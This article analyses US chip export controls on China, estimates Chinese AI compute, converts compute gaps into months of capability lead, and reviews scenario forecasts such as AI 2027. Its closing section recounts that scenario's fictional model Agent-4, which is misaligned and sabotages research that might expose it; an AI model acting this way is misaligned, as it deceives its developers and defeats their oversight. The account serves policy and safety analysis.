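# Chip export controls in the argument over racing or cooperating with China on AI

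## What the chip controls restrict and the strategies built on them

Since October 2022 the United States has banned, or required a licence for, exports to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and much of the equipment used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issues these rules, known as the chip controls. Their official purpose is national security. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, described them as an attempt to keep the United States ahead in a rivalry for dominance in AI.

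People whose main concern is AI safety disagree about whether the controls reduce the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or makes catastrophic weapons easy to obtain. Some want tighter controls. Others think the controls destroy any chance of cooperation with Beijing, and still others would keep them until China offers a worthwhile concession in return.

### Why governments restrict chips

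An AI developer needs algorithms, data, skilled people and compute, meaning the chips used to train and run AI models and the processing they supply. Governments struggle to control the first three because papers and code cross borders in seconds, data is easy to copy, and researchers change employers. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, gives four reasons why compute is easier to control: large data centres are hard to hide, chips, unlike published algorithms, can be withheld from buyers, chips can be counted, and very few companies make them.

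That last reason matters most. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the advanced ones. Three companies (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and it has never shipped one to China. American firms supply many of the other chipmaking tools. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export rules apply to a chip made in Taiwan if US technology, software or equipment went into making it, which is practically always the case for advanced chips.

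China is building its own chip supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips under the name Ascend, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them on older lithography machines, in smaller numbers and with lower performance. The controls cover chipmaking machines as well as chips because a ban on chips alone would shield Huawei from foreign competition in China while leaving it free to buy the machines needed to supply that market.

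Developers use compute to train models, to run the experiments that improve the next model, and to serve the finished model to users. A restriction can severely limit training while barely affecting the other two uses, and chips have repeatedly fallen outside the controls because of gaps like this.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. It restricted chips using two tests, one for arithmetic speed and one for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia promptly designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which matched the arithmetic speed of its best chips but had slower links, and sold them legally for a year. On 17 October 2023 the bureau dropped the test for links, lowered the performance threshold for requiring a licence, and added chipmaking tools to the controls.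 It also extended licensing to more countries. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explained that the bureau did this because it had seen Chinese entities obtain restricted items through third countries. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H100, then the company's leading chip, but whose fast memory makes it better suited to running models than to training them.

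In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment to its export controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs wrote in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that the aim was to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

The Biden administration's last move, on 13 January 2025, was far broader. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes what became known as the Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination in the world, but exempted 18 allies and partners. It capped the amount that many other countries could expect to receive and set a presumption of denial for the most sensitive ones. It also covered the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. Industry and allied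 governments protested. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and for eighteen months it put no general scheme in its place.

The US government reversed its policy on direct sales to China twice. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, which in practice stopped sales. In July it relented, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about security flaws in the chip and discouraging companies from buying it. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in exchange for a 25% cut of the sales. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents the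 H200 was not allowed into the country, and later that month that Beijing had cleared a first batch.

The H200 decision became law in January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under its conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of that product's shipments to users in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). American users can also buy chips newer than the H200. An independent laboratory must test each shipment to China before it leaves the United States, and the Chinese recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users.

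Chinese companies can also get remote access to chips by renting them in data centres abroad instead of importing them. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not state whether a data centre in Malaysia that sells computing time to a Chinese company holds its chips "for" that company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers of AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling.

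### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Commerce Department responded to this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released on 16 November 2026 and which took effect on publication three days later. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order now prescribes the term. Safety researchers use "superintelligence" in an older and narrower sense, to mean AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work.

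The main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows it will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the government presumes that the exporter knows this if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such companies as customers after it has its chips.

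"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives about 750.

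The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.8 million hours of H800 time to train. The H800 has the H100's arithmetic speed, so 750 such chips would need about five months to repeat the run. The threshold is far below what a leading developer uses in 2026, but it is enough to train modest models and run them. The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that operate as one pooled resource, so a single operator cannot avoid it by dividing its chips among linked sites. It is less clear whether a Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, and this may depend on how the bureau applies the definition.

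A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than other places to pass chips on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, except for a list of approved entities. The rule narrows the ways a chip foundry can show that a customer's design needs no licence, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Computing time needs no licence if it is used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for online shops and social media.

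The bureau will review applications for remote access case by case, so the rule bans nothing by itself and its effect depends on decisions still to come. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department holds the enforcement powers, but its leadership had resisted the rule. The bureau's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), relaying CNN, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for the restrictions, while Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's slower approach as a way to avoid "a blow-up with China".

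The new rule also has a legal weakness. The bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity falls outside the export rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau had backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. The House has passed that bill, but it is not law. In the new rule's preamble, the bureau nevertheless maintains that the 2023 wording always covered chips bought for a Chinese company's use abroad, and invites companies that read it differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls such assertions contestable.

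No amendment had appeared by early December. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) describes the same thresholds and the same five countries. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters that its reporting instructions may change. Beijing has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

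### A lead, an escalation or a concession

The capability lead is the time Chinese models take to match the best US models. If the lead were twelve months, an American developer that caught its newest model deceiving testers could stop for six months to study the problem and still be ahead. With a lead of two months, it would have to choose between pausing that long and staying ahead.

Many safety researchers accept the argument for the controls as a way to buy time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Using the buffer this way is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability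 so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so rules that hold those labs back also serve its business, and Amodei's estimates of how well the controls work are worth checking against those of people with no commercial stake.

China hawks in Washington support the same rules for a different reason. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) because it would help protect America's lead in the AI race. Moolenaar treats the lead as the goal, while for Amodei and Aschenbrenner much of its value depends on what developers do with it. A lead used only to develop AI faster would be worth little to someone who fears losing control of the technology.

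Critics see the controls as an escalation. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that an AI arms race between the two countries can have no winner and that they should cooperate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence for a Chinese sprint to superintelligence was thin and that the American story of a race was itself dangerous. The strongest version of this worry is that every new restriction, besides withholding some chips, convinces Beijing that Washington means to keep China behind for good. Chinese leaders would then invest heavily in domestic chips, share less about what their models can do, and treat any American proposal for joint limits as another attempt at containment. The United States would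 gain months on China but lose the cooperation that might have made that lead unnecessary.

There is also a case for trading chip access. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposed "Chips for Peace", modelled on the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. States that regulate their most powerful AI systems would share in the technology's benefits and use their control over the chip supply to keep outsiders from undercutting them. A bargain with China might exchange chips for limits on the pace of AI development, provided each side could verify that the other was complying.

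The United States already bargains with export controls, though so far for commercial ends. In July 2025 Bessent called the H20 restrictions a negotiating chip. That autumn, after trade talks with China, the government suspended its "Affiliates Rule", which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least half. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes the original suspension, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes its extension to 10 January 2027. China values such relief, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to exchange it for safety commitments. But a control given up for calm on trade is no longer available to exchange for limits on AI.

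The three strategies overlap more than their advocates tend to admit. A negotiator may favour strict controls now to have something to bargain with later, and Aschenbrenner expected a large American lead to end in an offer to China. The strategies conflict over timing, because a government that wants the longest possible lead will keep the controls just when a negotiator would want to trade them away.

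Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology and denies customers to Huawei, though his company profits from every sale.

### Whether the controls work and whether they help

Much of the public argument conflates two questions, whether the controls slow China's AI development and whether slowing China makes AI safer. In his statement on the November rule, Moolenaar addresses the first by talking about closed loopholes and treats the second as settled. Others often cite a strong new Chinese model as proof that the controls are bad policy, when at most it shows that they are weak.

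A person can answer yes to either question and no to the other, and each combination points to a different policy.

| | Slowing China makes AI safer | Slowing China does not make AI safer |
|---|---|---|
| The controls slow China | Keep or tighten them, because they buy months that developers can use for safety work. | Loosen them or trade them away, because they succeed at something harmful, such as frightening Beijing into haste. |
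| The controls do not slow China | Repair them or find another tool, because the aim is right and smuggling, rented chips or Huawei defeat it. | Drop them, because they cost sales and goodwill and bring no gain in safety. |

Whether the controls slow China and whether slowing China helps are questions that need different evidence. Analysts study the first by counting chips, following smugglers and comparing models. The second depends on how governments and companies would behave in situations that have not arisen yet, so counting chips will not settle it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by ChinaTechNews, called the November rule the first good-faith attempt in a year and a half to close loopholes. He may well be right, but a reader who agrees with him could still think the rule is a mistake if they doubt that slowing China helps.

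The more effective the controls are, the more it matters whether slowing China is a good idea. But even controls that fail to slow China can do harm, because China's government may resent a failed attempt as much as a successful one.

Even people who keep these two apart can overlook a further distinction, between hostile states misusing AI and developers losing control of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the November rule by the harm hostile states could do with advanced AI through weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Those are reasons to keep the technology from those states, but they don't directly address the fear that a model will escape its developer's control, which could happen in California as easily as in Hangzhou. For someone whose main fear is loss of control, the export controls help only if they lead to something else, such as a slower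 race or a more careful winner, and that link needs its own argument.

### The order of the judgements

An official deciding whether to license a large sale of H200s, or whether to lower the 12-million-unit threshold, has to make the judgements below. They build on one another, and only the first is about effectiveness.

1. How far does the decision change the compute gap, the ratio of the compute available to US developers to that available to Chinese developers, and how many months of capability lead is the change worth? The conversion is uncertain, partly because of distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one in order to copy its abilities. Scenario forecasts and wargames often assume an answer.
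2. Would American developers spend the extra months on safety, or on a further advance?
3. How does the trailing country, the one whose best models are behind and at present China, behave as the gap widens? It might grow cautious, cut corners, steal models or attack data centres.
4. How many frontier developers, organisations able to train models at or near the highest capability of the day, does the decision leave in the world? Does scarcity of chips push Chinese labs towards open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run or alter?
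5. How much does it matter which country builds superintelligence first?
6. Does denying chips to China raise the risk of a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes them?
7. What does the decision do to talks between the two governments on AI safety?
8. What would Beijing give for relief from the controls, and could the United States verify that it kept its side?

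## Estimating China's compute and converting it into a lead in months

A Chinese developer can use chips made in China, import foreign ones legally, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips in a data centre abroad. Any estimate of China's compute is a sum of these terms:

China's compute = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips + remote access

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates what Chinese companies had built, bought or rented by about the start of 2026.

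| Source of compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

### How each term can be wrong

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. But converting these imports to H100-equivalents distorts the figure. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

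Institute for Progress (2026) estimated in March that the January rule on H200s could let up to a million of the chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips Chinese factories would produce in 2026. Few seem to have arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* described the shipments as stalled, and Forkast reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei.

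The research institute Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress comparison implies only about 250,000 H100-equivalents for the whole country. Part of the difference may come from memory. Epoch AI's estimate includes 430,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 with a slower kind of memory, and only about 240,000 with high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year, so Huawei's 2026 output is a poor guide to what it can sustain.

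These figures are also based on the chips' specifications rather than their performance in practice. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Smuggling is harder to estimate because most of the evidence comes from people who got caught. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists traced out of legitimate supply chains, and separately estimates sales by vendors in China. Known cases come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the total depends mainly on the share of smuggling that becomes publicly known, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10% to 80%. A single indictment, over servers from the American manufacturer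 Supermicro, raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Remote access is the largest and least certain term. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates it at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly everything on the world market that a Chinese customer could rent, and she thinks the true figure is probably near the lower one if press reports have covered most of the large deals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes one such deal, worth $1.2 billion, that gives Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider, and says that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. The November rule could reduce this term in 2027 if the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses licences.

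ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which calculates how many chips Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. This estimate too is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the result depends on an assumed utilisation rate. The calculation gives a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, then scales it up by assuming that the whole fleet is 20% utilised. Assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million.

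### Two figures in Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls and reports that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It cites an estimate that if the United States strengthened its restrictions, it would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

The two percentages match those in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which combined the two companies' published product plans with estimates of how many chips each could make. McGuire got 4% and 2% by assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which he considered very aggressive. In his median case, with half as many chips, Huawei's share is just under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic therefore used the figures more favourable to Huawei, although it presented them as a plain forecast. Epoch AI's model of memory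 supply gives a similar result of under 4% in 2026, and 6% at the most.

Both percentages compare one year's production by two companies, so they don't measure the whole compute gap. They leave out the chips China already has and any it imports, smuggles or rents, as well as American chips that Nvidia does not make. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google's own chips alone amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's median for all of China.

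Nvidia disputes that Chinese industry is weak. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at home "is a fact". The claim helps Nvidia's case for being allowed to sell there. It could be true even if McGuire's numbers are right, since a Chinese model can run well on Huawei chips while Huawei makes too few of them. Forkast cites a Bernstein Research projection that domestic production capacity will exceed Chinese demand by 2028. But that would not close the compute gap if Chinese companies could afford far fewer chips than American companies.

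The figure of 11 is harder to check because Anthropic attributes it only to "one study", and the best-known public calculations give other numbers. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 sales, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Much of the spread depends on whether American developers can use the very fast 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's newest chips, which the H200 lacks.

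ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough check on the 11-fold gap. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of about 20 million. If US developers could use all the rest, they would have about 6 times as much compute as China. Without any rented chips, China would have about 1.8 million, and the gap would be about 10-fold. An 11-fold gap is therefore plausible if the United States has closed the rental route, but it is well above the gap at the time of ChinaTalk's count.

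### From a ratio to a number of months

Suppose the largest American training run uses R times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, and the size of the largest runs grows g times a year. The Chinese run is then as large as the American one was t years ago, where g multiplied by itself t times equals R. Taking natural logarithms gives

lead in years = ln R / ln g

With R = 11 and g = 5, the lead is 2.40 / 1.61, or about 1.5 years (18 months). With McGuire's growth rate of 4.2 times a year since 2018, it would be 20 months.

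Better algorithms also let developers get more from the same chips. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, "effective" compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, and the lead becomes 2.40 / 2.71 years, or about 11 months. The lead shrinks because the trailing country needs less hardware each year to reach a given level. This assumes that Chinese developers get the new methods as soon as American ones do. If they were a full year behind on algorithms, they would have a third of the efficiency as well as an eleventh of the chips, and the lead would be about 15 months.

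| Compute gap | Where the ratio comes from | Lead if only hardware grows (g = 5) | Lead if algorithms improve too (g = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Illustration | 5 months | 3 months |
| 6 | Rough current access, from ChinaTalk's figures | 13 months | 8 months |
| 11 | Anthropic's figure for tighter rules | 18 months | 11 months |
| 25 | Nvidia's output in 2026 against Huawei's | 24 months | 14 months |

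Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the compute gap always adds the same amount, three months at g = 15 and five at g = 5, whether the gap goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. Closing the rental route completely would move the gap from 6 to 10 and add two to four months. Anyone who claims a much larger gain from that step alone is relying on something other than the number of chips.

### Why the measured lead is shorter

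Tests of actual models mostly show leads below 11 months. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and January 2026, with a range of four to fourteen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, placed DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. That comparison is related because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at "several months or more".

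These measurements depend on which tests the evaluators choose, and a developer can train a model to do well on familiar ones. Evaluators also mostly compare publicly available models. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, and it says Chinese labs now keep their best models proprietary too, so the lead between the companies' best models could be longer or shorter than the lead between their public ones.

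Part of the shortfall comes from using the wrong ratio. The ratio of eleven is for a future with tighter rules, so it makes little sense to test it against models that Chinese companies trained while they could rent chips freely. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest models. ChinaTalk doubts that distant data centres suit large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with them, but the delay between Beijing and Malaysia should matter little if the chips that have to exchange data constantly are all in Malaysia.

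A sixfold gap in compute converts to a lead of eight months when improving algorithms are included, almost exactly the lead measured in the tests. The match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out distillation and treats a country's chips as if they all went into one training run.

A developer that distils a stronger model, by training its own on that model's answers, gets much of the benefit of the owner's research and compute at a small fraction of the cost. Anthropic alleges that Chinese labs do this on a large scale, through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that distillation compensates for the labs' lack of compute. Anthropic sells the models that it says others are copying. Its complaint may well be accurate, but it includes no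 estimate of how many months distillation is worth.

Distillation matters for the formula because a copier's delay depends largely on how soon it can access the new American model and how long its own training takes. A wider compute gap would then add fewer months to the lead than the table suggests. But the copier needs a capable model to start from, and Anthropic points out that effective distillation takes a minimum amount of compute. A distilled model may also match its teacher on common tests but fall behind on unfamiliar work, so the measured lead would be shorter than the real one.

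The formula also requires the ratio of compute between two training runs, but the estimates above are for whole countries. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, for example, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of 5. It then supposed that China gathered chips equal to 10% of the world total into a single national project, while the leading American company had 15% to 20%. The ratio between the two projects would be only 1.5 to 2, a lead of two to five months by the formula.

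China had not done this in 2024, when, by an estimate from the same source, DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI had 5% to 10%. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. If so, OpenAI would have four times the compute of a Chinese company with a quarter of its country's chips, which converts to a lead of six to ten months. Concentration could explain some of the shortfall, even without a national project, if the largest Chinese company holds a bigger share of its country's compute than the largest American one.

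Finally, most chips are used to serve users rather than to train the next model. In ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, the dedicated training cluster accounts for only about 128,000 of the minimum 558,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly all the rest serve users. A Chinese developer with fewer customers, or one willing to give them slower service, can put a larger share into training and keep its best model close to the best American models. The shortage would then limit how many people can use the model and how many AI agents a company can run at once. Benchmarks measure neither, so a small lead on tests can coexist with a large difference in what each country can do with AI.

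### Whether a lead in compute compounds

The discussion so far has treated the compute gap as fixed, but Anthropic argues that the gap reinforces itself, because a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". Researchers test new ideas by training models, so a company with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research rather than for training or running its public models. It adds that more chips also lead to better products, whose revenue funds more research.

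The argument becomes stronger if AI does the research, because there would then be more ideas than chips to test them on. The AI Futures Project modelled a research workforce a thousand times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, and found that progress sped up only 25 times because compute was limited. China's large supply of engineers would matter little under those conditions. However, the figure of 25 depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet observed a comparable speedup.

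A lead might compound quickly. For example, suppose the compute gap starts at 6 and American algorithms improve threefold a year while Chinese ones only double, with no copying in either direction. After two years the effective gap is 13.5, and the lead has grown from 8 months to between 11 and 12. But automated research would also speed up progress as a whole, so a given gap would be worth fewer months. If effective compute grew 100 times a year instead of 15, a gap of 6 would be worth less than five months. Far more would happen in each of those months, so a shorter lead could still mean a larger difference in ability. However, the number of months is what matters to a developer that wants to pause and study a dangerous model.

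The measured gaps do not yet show compounding. The American lead averaged seven months over three years, with large swings, which looks more like China keeping pace than steadily falling behind. The AI Futures Project suggests one reason is that algorithmic secrets leak, even through conversations with the models. Most of these measurements come from before AI did much AI research, so they are weak evidence of what happens afterwards. If American companies began keeping both their best models and their methods to themselves, the leaks would slow and compounding would become more likely.

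The opposite claim is that scarcity defeats the controls by making Chinese developers more efficient. Epoch AI describes how this could work. Developers short of chips write software that gets more out of each one, and those who have to use Huawei's chips expose faults that Huawei can then fix. Better chips would then help the labs build better models. Epoch AI considers this cycle to be in its early stages, with Huawei's software still years behind Nvidia's and Chinese labs choosing Nvidia chips whenever they can get them.

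DeepSeek, the usual example of a company made efficient by chip scarcity, is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. The AI Futures Project points out that the company bought many of its chips before the controls took hold, and that early reports put its training budget at $6 million while later analysis put the real cost nearer $1.6 billion. The smaller figure probably covers a single training run, and the larger one the company's whole investment in hardware. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025.

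Efficiency has limits as a substitute for compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, Chinese developers would need an efficiency lead of about 20 months over American ones to cancel a sixfold compute gap, and about 26 months to cancel an elevenfold gap. They would also have to keep their methods secret, because an American company that copied a more efficient method could apply it to several times as many chips.

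## What scenario forecasts and wargames assume about the compute gap

Several groups have tried to work out what the United States and China would do while one of them leads in AI, which can't be inferred from the length of the lead alone. They write scenarios, which follow one possible future step by step, or run wargames (also called tabletop exercises), in which people play governments and companies and a moderator decides what their moves lead to. Every scenario or wargame has to assume how much compute each country has, and readers can mistake that assumption for a result.

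### The shrinking lead in *AI 2027*

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which set the pattern for later forecasts, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027. He argued that the United States would need a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, to get through the dangerous period safely. He did not count on chip controls to provide that lead, because he thought China could make good enough chips in large numbers and build power plants faster than America could. He worried most about spies stealing model weights and research secrets. Huawei's output, a few percent of Nvidia's in 2026, has so far fallen well short of what he feared.

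The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a similar scenario with numbers. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and two of his four co-authors came from forecasting and AI policy. The scenario has a fictional leading American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. The table shows how the gap between them changes over the scenario.

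| Date in the story | Compute | DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China has 12% of the world total, and almost half of that works for a group led by DeepCent | About 6 months |
| February 2027 | 40% of China's compute is at one protected site | China steals OpenBrain's newest model |
| August 2027 | China 10%, OpenBrain 20%, all US companies 70% | 2 months |
| November 2027, race ending | No change given | 3 months |
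| December 2027, slowdown ending | OpenBrain 50%, five times DeepCent's share | None |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | No change given | Slightly behind and losing ground |

The scenario's figure of 12% has held up well, though partly for the wrong reasons. ChinaTalk's count for the start of 2026 works out at about 14%. In the scenario, China smuggles chips, buys older ones and makes its own, but there is no mention of it renting chips located abroad, which is the largest item in ChinaTalk's count.

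Kokotajlo and colleagues based the six-month lag on DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out in January 2025, a month after the OpenAI model it matched. They judged the true lag to be longer than a month because OpenAI probably had a comparable model in-house months earlier. Their guess is close to the seven or eight months that evaluators have measured since.

In the scenario, China's leaders respond to the shortage of chips by nationalising AI research. Companies first share ideas, then pool their chips, and more than 80% of new chips go to a data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. By August 2027 DeepCent has nearly all of China's compute, while American compute remains split among rivals. The United States therefore has seven times as much compute as China, but its leading project has only twice as much as DeepCent. No such merger is visible yet, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were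 still getting their chips separately in 2026.

The AI Futures Project meant this as a case favourable to China. It assumed that the United States would keep enforcing the controls poorly, that China would centralise almost completely within about a year, and that American companies would barely centralise at all. It expected each country's share of the world's chips to stay flat through 2027, partly because it estimated that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

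In the scenario, China also tries to catch up by stealing OpenBrain's model weights. Chinese spies believe they can steal a full set only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so they wait for Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. In February 2027 they copy it in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The theft brings DeepCent closer to OpenBrain, but with half as many chips it works at half the pace and can't catch up.

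By August, AI has made OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25 times faster than its human staff could manage alone, up from 10 times in June. At those speeds, a two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of progress at the pace of human staff alone. The difference in ability is large, but OpenBrain still has only two months to stop and examine a dangerous model.

### What the lead does in each ending

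In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its latest model, Agent-4, is misaligned (it pursues goals its developers did not intend) and is sabotaging research that might expose this. The team wants to shelve the model. Opponents of shelving it reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials votes six to four, and the story has one ending for each result.

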